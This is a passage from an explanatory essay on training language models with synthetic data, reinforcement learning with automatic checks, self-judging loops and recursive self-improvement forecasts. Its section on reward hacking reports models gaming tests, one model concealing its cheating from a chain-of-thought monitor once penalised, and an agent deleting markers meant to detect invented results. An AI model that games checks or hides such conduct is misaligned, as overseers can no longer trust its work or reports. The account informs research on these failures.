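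So the 1% claim is correct, but the harm at 1% may be too small to notice. The claim also assumes that the synthetic data stay wrong in the same way as the dataset grows, although better models should make smaller errors. Dohmatob and colleagues add that larger models can suffer more from bad synthetic data, at least up to a certain size. Their result concerns whether the model does as well as it would have with real data only, so it is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound, which concerns whether the model keeps getting worse.

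Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case they describe, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer is also a lead author of the Gerstgrasser paper, so this review isn't neutral, but researchers do define collapse inconsistently.

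### Tests on larger models

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether the problem also affects capable models. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, whose training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text either with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

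After training on its own output, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompts. The 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text rose by 5% to 9%. Keeping only the texts that were most predictable to the model, or only the least predictable, didn't raise the average score either. In a control run, training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the training settings didn't cause the drop.

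Nakamura and colleagues call this "collapse", which seems too strong for a loss of one or two points. But their experiment is good evidence against the idea that a strong enough model will improve by training on its own unchecked text. They found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the benchmark scores, and suspect that the text's quality caused the loss instead. When GPT-4o compared samples, it chose the original training text over the synthetic text in 77% to 98% of cases. The models were small by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on the largest ones.

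Averages may also hide changes in the language. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models, surface markers become more common while deep syntax disappears. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes that developers who can't tell which pages people wrote use a detector to limit the influence of machine-written text. It tests this over ten rounds of training with GPT-2 and a model with 360 million weights.

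### Why developers still use synthetic text

Developers nevertheless train on a lot of model-written text, because they usually add information that the model being trained lacks. In distillation, a stronger model writes the text. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, and models with fewer than 10 million weights can learn to write simple, coherent English from it. The small model improves because the large model's text contains information it lacks, so the gains shrink as it catches up. Distillation can therefore give cheaper models abilities that stronger models already have, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

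Meta encountered this limit with Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the versions with 8 and 70 billion weights improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more competent model, but that training the 405-billion-weight version on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. These initial experiments used programming data, so they are weaker evidence about other subjects. Meta worked around the problem by running the model's programs and using the results in training, which adds information from outside the model.

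Training a model on its own rewrites of real text can help, even without a stronger model to write them. In the SEAL experiments, a model learned much more from a passage when it also trained on its own list of the passage's implications. The facts came from the passage, and the list made them easier to learn. Meta similarly trained Llama on its own translations of programs into less common programming languages, for which there was less training data. The original program supplies the content, and a compiler can catch many of the errors.

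People also add information when they choose what to keep. Picking the best of four answers adds at most two bits, since there are only four possible choices, but millions of choices add up. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers use such rankings in training, including both the preferred and the rejected answers. People also select text less formally on the web. If a hotel owner deletes a sentence from a chatbot's draft about a swimming pool that the hotel doesn't have, the published page is more accurate than the draft, and a model that trains on it gains information the first model lacked.

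### Neither endless improvement nor ruin

Training a model on its own unchecked text produces no expected gain, even in the first round. In a feedback loop, each round adds a fraction r of the previous round's gain, so later rounds have nothing to build on. Sampling errors then make the model slightly worse. When training on synthetic text does improve a model, the likely source of the improvement is a stronger teacher model, a source document, or the person or program that selected the text.

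The prediction that models will collapse assumes that developers will discard their human text, which they have no reason to do. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading companies already have large collections of text from before chatbots became common. They also calculate that if models merely copied word frequencies, humanity could train trillions of them before noticing the onset of total collapse. That figure comes from a toy model, and rare words can still vanish in the first few rounds. They forecast that average performance won't deteriorate catastrophically but that models will lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much or how fast.

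Real conditions also differ from all of these experiments because the web contains text from many companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of models learning from one another. Such training could spread knowledge between models, as distillation does, or give them all the same errors.

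Developers can compare each new model with the previous one and return to the old weights if the new one is worse. This makes a long, unnoticed decline in general ability unlikely. But a benchmark average would hardly change if a model could no longer describe a rare disease or write in a language with few speakers, so developers have to test for such losses separately.

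## Training on output that has been checked

When a model trains on its own texts about the capital of Australia, the effects of the texts that name Sydney and the texts that name Canberra cancel out, and on average the model learns nothing. If an editor who knows the answer first removes every text that names Sydney, each remaining text raises the score for "Canberra" and none lowers it. The selection passes the editor's knowledge to the trained model, which is then right more often than the model that wrote the texts.

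A program can often check the output in place of an editor, by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or running a piece of code on test cases. Companies now rely heavily on such checks to train their reasoning models. How much a model can improve this way depends on the quality of the check, and on what the model can learn where no check exists.

### From filtering to rewards

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early version of this loop, called STaR, in 2022. A model wrote out reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it.

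Filtering of this kind discards failed attempts, though the model could learn from them. Reinforcement learning uses both failed and successful attempts. It gives each output a number, called the reward, then makes outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable.

Chatbot developers first used this widely in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

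P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The chatbot is then trained on new prompts, and the reward model scores its answers, so people don't have to judge each one. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

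A reward model makes mistakes, and training can raise its scores without improving the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### One training update

A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for the reasoning models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with those of the others. The result is the answer's advantage:

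advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
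| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

The program then treats each answer like training text, but multiplies the size of every step by the advantage. For example, when the model gave "all" a probability of 0.245 after "the cat slept", a pretraining step of size 1 raised the score for "all" by 0.755. The same step now raises the score by 1.73 × 0.755 = 1.31 if "all" occurs in a correct answer, and lowers it by 0.44 if the answer is wrong. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including irrelevant tokens and mistakes that didn't change the result. But over many answers, the scores of tokens that make success more likely rise the most.

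GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Once an update has raised a rewarded answer's probability by a set proportion, the formula gives no credit for raising it further. A penalty also keeps the model fairly close to an earlier version of itself. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the additional network that PPO, an older method, needs to estimate how well an answer is going. That network is often as large as the model.

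If all 8 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 8 succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 90% for p = 25%, about 8% for p = 1%, and 0.08% for p = 0.01%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time.

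### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with no instruction tuning. The company gave it no examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format.

DeepSeek describes using about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic for its reinforcement learning, all with answers that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final result with the known one, and for code, it ran tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

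At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the software took the most common of several answers. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The reward didn't depend on length or checking, but these habits became more common because answers that showed them were more often correct.

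Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the typical answer length jumped.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and rewards from models of human preferences. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, but its 79.8% on AIME was barely higher than R1-Zero's score, so the mathematical ability had come almost entirely from training with automatic checks.

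A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit, so the verdicts on 5.3 million answers contain less than 0.7 megabytes of information. It seems unlikely that the model learned mathematics from so little information alone. DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning with bringing out the model's reasoning, but also says that pretrained models already have substantial potential for it. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

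### New ability or greater reliability

If reinforcement learning only selects from what a base model can already do, the trained model cannot solve any problem that the base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave the models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@k). The problems involved mathematics, programming and images, and most of the models had 7 to 32 billion weights.

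The trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Half of the problems are of type A and half of type B:

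| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, type A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, type B | 1% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

When the model answers a type B problem in a group of 8 attempts, all 8 are nearly always wrong, so it rarely learns anything from them. Meanwhile, training on type A problems pushes the shared weights towards methods that work on those problems, and the model can lose the rare approach that worked on type B. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt per problem but fell with 256 attempts.

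Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics questions, there were 25 that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, a very small sample. Programs are much harder to get right by luck, and the results for programming followed the same pattern.

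By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's written reasoning, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. A teacher can supply methods that the student would never have tried, and that a check could therefore never have rewarded.

Other researchers think the training runs in this study were too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however often it tried. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On tasks the original already did well, the trained model solved few or no problems that the original could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning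 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can produce gains beyond the base model, in this case by ordering the training problems by difficulty.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because on long tasks greater reliability can amount to a new ability. As calculated earlier, a model that gets 99% of steps right solves a 50-step problem 61% of the time. A base model that gets only 80% right solves it about once in 70,000 attempts, so all 1,024 attempts in a test would almost certainly fail. Training that takes the model from 80% to 99% lets it solve problems it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new kind of step.

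The example also shows why the choice of problems matters. A model trained only on the 50-step problem would learn almost nothing, since every attempt in practically every group would fail. The base model solves 5-step problems 33% of the time, so it can learn from those first and move on to longer ones. Yue and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The experiments don't show that the same limit applies to longer training on problems that get harder as the model improves, and Yue and colleagues describe their result as a limitation of current methods.

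### When the model is its own judge

All of these experiments use known answers or tests that people prepared. A loop that could run without them would be much closer to a model improving itself. The term "self-improvement" is often used more loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop run without continuous human supervision, but allows teacher models, separate verifiers and other outside help.

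For a model to improve using only its own judgment, it has to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model gets by filtering or reweighting its answers with its own verdicts. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct, and that it accepts all of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that are correct is

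0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.69

so the gap is 29 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would achieve nothing.

Whether accuracy keeps rising in later rounds depends on which mistakes the model accepts. Suppose that after each round of training, the model gives each answer as often as it appeared among the accepted answers. If the model accepts every correct answer and a random 30% of wrong ones, its accuracy rises from 40% to 69%, then 88%, then 96%. If it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and rejects the rest, only those mistakes remain after the first round, and its accuracy stays at 69%. Song and colleagues found that the gap usually vanished after two or three rounds, which is much closer to the second case.

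In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues named this gain "sharpening", because the training concentrates probability on the answers the model itself scores highest. A model that needed many attempts and a vote to reach an answer can learn to give it on the first attempt. This can save a great deal of computation, but the best answer available is still the one the model would have selected with more time.

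Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a vote to check a model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer that matched the most common one got a reward of 1. On two of the three sets of training problems, the model's best results on other competition problems were about as good as when it was trained with the true answers. At its best, it was roughly twice as accurate as before training.

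With DAPO, a larger set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to nearly every problem, after a string of essentially random tokens. Its answers therefore agreed with each other, which produced an almost perfect reward. Training with the true answers kept improving the model past that point.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, before the collapse. This works, but it reintroduces an outside check. The early gains also call for some caution, because Qwen2.5-Math models improve under almost any reward. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families did not show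 this effect, so some of the gain probably came from behavior particular to Qwen.

In *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model also wrote the questions. It answered them by majority vote and trained on the results, which improved its mathematical reasoning.

### Better self-checks

More careful checking helps. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models write up to eight solutions to each question and judge them for consistency, factual accuracy and correctness. In the strictest version, the model made each judgment five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The model then trained on the solutions that passed. For the model with 4 billion weights, Lee and Liang report gains of 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming.

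These figures make the gains look larger than they were, because each adds together the gains on two tests. The mathematics figure is the sum of a 10.0-point gain on one competition and a 6.7-point gain on another, so the average gain was about 8 points. The model did improve, though, and the filter mattered. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it had been at the start. Lee and Liang also used tests with known answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

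Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much the missing answers cost. They used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Gemma 3 4B got these average scores:

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% |
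| The model, one round | 40.7% |
| The model, with feedback and revised answers | 42.2% |
| The model, three rounds | 44.1% |
| The model, from easy puzzles to hard ones | 44.8% |
| True answers | 53.3% |

Another comparison varied only the second round of training. After a first round on its own verdicts, the model reached 43.3% at best when the second round also used its own verdicts, but 53.2% when the second round used the true answers. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, the scores were 20.3% and 30.2%.

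Model size made a large difference. A version with 1 billion weights gained almost nothing from its own verdicts, going from 7.8% to 8.4%. With feedback and revision, the version with 12 billion weights reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. Qi and colleagues found only modest gains on more realistic reasoning problems, and sometimes losses. So a capable model can do almost as well without true answers on one kind of puzzle, but this is weak evidence that it could do so generally.

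For the loop to continue, the judge has to improve along with the writer, which doesn't happen automatically. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model barely got better at judging solutions when it practised solving mathematics problems, going from 45.6% to 46.0%. When it practised judging its own solutions instead, it reached 62.3%, and it also became slightly better at solving problems than it did through direct training. A 7-billion-weight model trained to judge was about as accurate as one trained to solve, with answers a quarter as long. But the verdicts used for training came from known answers, so the experiment shows how to make better use of an outside check while still depending on one.

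Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Every model could recognise a correct fact before it could recall it unprompted, and lost the ability to recall it before the ability to recognise it. Self-training could therefore use recognition to improve recall, but only for facts that the model has met often enough to recognise and not often enough to recall.

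Self-checks can also fail when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer in place of the old one, the models gave only the new answer when asked the question, but often accepted both answers when asked to check them. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

### Why AlphaZero could go further

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the best-known example of a system that learned by playing against itself. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, Go or shogi. In each position, it used its network to search through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network produced on its own. It then trained the network to predict the move selected by the search and the winner of the game, which improved later searches. After a few hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played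 chess better than Stockfish, the strongest conventional program it faced.

The result of each game also contains very little information. Even for the tens of millions of chess games AlphaZero played against itself, the results total less than ten megabytes. So the small amount of information in the verdicts on R1-Zero's answers doesn't prove that it had all its abilities beforehand. The rules of chess already determine the right answers, as axioms do in mathematics, so a system can find good moves through computation alone.

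AlphaZero had several advantages that language models usually lack. The rules of the game determine every result exactly, so it can't exploit a mistaken verdict. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so it keeps both winning and losing, whereas a language model trained on a fixed set of problems gradually runs out of ones it sometimes gets wrong. Searching is also easier, because a chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at each point. An unfinished answer is also hard to judge, since a reasoning model may later correct what it has written.

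An exact and unlimited check allowed AlphaZero to become far stronger than any human player, but its playing strength still levelled off after a steep early rise.

In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues brought some of these advantages to language models with Absolute Zero. One model writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will print or finding an input that produces a given result, and then tries to solve them. Running the program in Python checks the answer. The model also gets a reward for writing puzzles that it solves only some of the time, which keeps the difficulty close to its own level, as an evenly matched opponent would. It improved at programming and mathematics without any human-written practice problems, though it had already learned from human text in pretraining.

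R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published the same year, has a similar design but decides the answers to its mathematics questions by majority vote. Unlike Python, majority voting became less reliable as the questions got harder, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

### Where checks exist and how they fail

| Kind of work | Available check | Main weakness |
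|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | The rules of the game | None for the game itself |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement may not express the intended problem |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | Comparison with the known answer | Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Programming | Test cases | Tests cover only some situations |
| Laboratory science | An experiment | Slow, expensive and noisy |
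| Essays, advice and plans | People or a reward model | The judge can be wrong or easy to please |

Many kinds of work have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. For example, a program can test whether code runs, but not whether another engineer will understand it in two years. The speed of checking also matters. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at it than its predecessor.

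Training adjusts a model based only on the reward, which may not match what the developer intended. If some output gets a high reward without doing the task, training makes that output more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if tests check a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will pass, though it can't sort any other list.

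Such a trick can spread even if it starts out very rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a trick that always passes, and the rest are genuine attempts that pass 5% of the time. If the model trains only on answers that pass, and its next answers follow the same proportions, the trick appears in 17% of answers after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. It spreads this quickly because genuine attempts at a hard task rarely pass, so the risk is greatest on the problems where a developer most wants progress.

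In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as a success. The model often wrote about this plan in its chain of thought, so another model could detect the cheating. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

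Reward models are even easier to exploit, because they are neural networks whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. For this reason, DeepSeek didn't use them for reasoning tasks. In the final training stage of R1, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. A developer can therefore gain a little from an unreliable check by stopping early, but can't keep improving a model by optimising against it. Better tests, hidden tests and human inspection all help, though each has to improve as the model gets better at finding gaps.

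### Returns to more reinforcement learning

A reliable check doesn't tell a developer how much improvement more computation will buy. Ord's estimate of the returns came from a single OpenAI chart. A larger study by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, led from Meta in 2025, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to compare training methods. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

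R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 70%, M = 1,000 processor-hours and B = 1, it reaches 45% after 1,000 hours. Increasing the computation to 10,000 hours raises the success rate to 65.5%, and increasing it to 100,000 hours adds only 4 more points, for a rate of 69.5%.

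Unlike the loss in pretraining, the success rate rises quickly in the middle of the curve and then levels off, partly because it cannot exceed 100%. But the fitted ceilings were often well below that. Some choices, such as the loss function and the precision of the arithmetic, raised the ceiling, while others only changed how fast training approached it. The curves were regular enough for the team to predict the result of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its early stages.

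Longer tasks require more computation for each reward. R1-Zero could generate up to 65,536 tokens before its answer was checked, and an agent may work for hours before it receives a single reward. If the task is also hard, most groups of attempts contain no successes and so provide no training signal.

The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a particular model, set of problems and training method. A company can get past it with a better base model, harder problems that can still be checked reliably, or a better training method. Running the same training loop for longer won't get past it, so further progress depends on research that produces these improvements.

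## Models that help build their successors

Language models now do part of the research that companies need to improve models beyond the level where a reinforcement-learning run plateaus. If the next model is a better researcher, it should find the next improvement sooner.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The British statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so it doesn't cover the situation in 2026, when models do some research tasks much faster than people and others badly.

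People now use the term recursive self-improvement both strictly and loosely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. No company has shown such a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats the subject more loosely, describing engineers who direct and review code that Claude writes. OpenAI wants to build a system that can do research itself and, according to The Indian Express, says it is making strong progress towards having one by March 2028.

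Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun or is years away. The speed of the self-improvement loop depends partly on how much people are involved, because they can only read, discuss and decide so much in a day.

### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

The most literal examples of self-improvement do not change the model's weights. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which starts with a short program that improves other programs. The program sends a piece of code to GPT-4, asks for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. The researchers then had the program improve its own code, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

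GPT-4 suggested known search methods, such as beam search and genetic algorithms, which keep several candidates and build on the best. The researchers tried the rewritten program on tasks it hadn't practised. On a type of logic puzzle, the original version scored about 21% and the rewritten one 75%. On an assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the program got worse as it rewrote itself, so a loop like this only works if the model is good enough to make changes that help.

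The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, does something similar with a programming agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, nobody can write such proofs for ordinary software, so this system tests each change instead. In every round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a task it failed, and has it edit its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with poor scores stay in the archive too, because later changes to them may produce better agents.

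The experiment ran for 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another programming test. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Scores rose less when the first agent made all the changes, which is evidence that letting improved agents make further changes contributed to the gains.

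The final agent was about as good as the best ones that people had written for public use, which means much of the gain was catching up with human engineers. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The agents also learned to pass tests, which doesn't guarantee good software. METR's *Notes* from March 2026 report that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to stop inventing test results, and one agent removed the markers used to detect invented results.

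### Models that speed up training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, comes closer to the loop Good described, because Google used some of its results in training later models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, used 49. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

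DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one of the operations used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the rest of the training took as long as before. DeepMind's team called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. If a new model came out twice a year and each saved another 1%, halving the training time would take about 35 years. But many such projects can run at once, and one result from 2025 is weak evidence of what stronger models can find.

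In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an agent work for about two days on the training code of nanochat, his small open language model. The agent changed the code, trained a model for a few minutes, and kept the change if the loss fell. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. The kept changes also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. A company can't test 700 changes in full-sized training runs, so it has to rely on small runs, whose results sometimes don't carry over to big ones.

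Anthropic tests each of its new models by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. There is much less left to gain in real training runs, because engineers have already spent years optimising that code, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times faster.

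### A simple model of the loop

Whether such gains add up to an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let R be the total amount of research so far, and A the level of the software, for instance how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computation. A common model is

A = R^r

where r describes how well research pays off. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes it only about 1.4 times as good. (This r isn't the ratio between successive gains from the first section, though in both cases growth accelerates only above 1.)

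The model then adds the feedback. AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, at twice the speed, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

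| r | Months for each doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, … | approaches 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, … | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192, … | grows without limit |

With r = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months, which would make the software infinitely good. This can't happen. The 28th doubling would take 45 minutes, starting from software 134 million times as good as today's. But each new model has to be trained before it can do any research. If training takes three months, the fifth doubling takes as long as the training run. If no later doubling can be faster, the software still improves 16-fold a year, but it never becomes infinitely good.

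The value of r can also change. The easiest improvements may come first, and every task needs some minimum amount of computation, however good the software. New data can run short, particularly where checking an answer requires a laboratory or a long trial. More chips and power would help, but factories and power plants take years to build. Any of these limits can push r below 1 after a period above it.

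### How large r is

Nobody can measure r for AI research directly, because no company has yet handed all of its research to AI. Economists instead estimate it from past software development, by comparing the effort that went into a kind of software with how much the software improved. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho did this for the chess program Stockfish and got about 0.8, which is slightly too low for acceleration. Other kinds of software gave higher values.

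In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research, with 1.2 in the middle. In the simple model, these values lead to completely different futures:

- With r = 0.4, the first three doublings take 12, 34 and 96 months.
- With r = 1.2, they take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, and the total approaches 110 months, or about nine years.
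- With r = 3.6, they take 12, 7.3 and 4.4 months, and the total approaches 30 months.

The estimates vary widely because the data are poor. Researchers can count employees but can't easily measure how good the employees' ideas were, and past software improved partly because computers did. Estimates based on human research may also not hold for AI. An AI system that does research well can be copied a thousand times, but the copies may all have the same blind spots.

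### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers spend a lot of their time testing ideas, and the tests need computers. This limits the speedup from better researchers, which the simple model applies to all of the research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four of writing code, two of reading and making decisions, and four of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 6.5 weeks. Even if AI did the coding and the thinking instantly, the project would take four weeks, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

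O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects to forecasts of imminent superintelligence on the grounds that faster engineers put more pressure on computing clusters, power, clean data and the systems that check results. He offers no measurements, but the argument is common and seems at least partly right. People disagree about how much it matters.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

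labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

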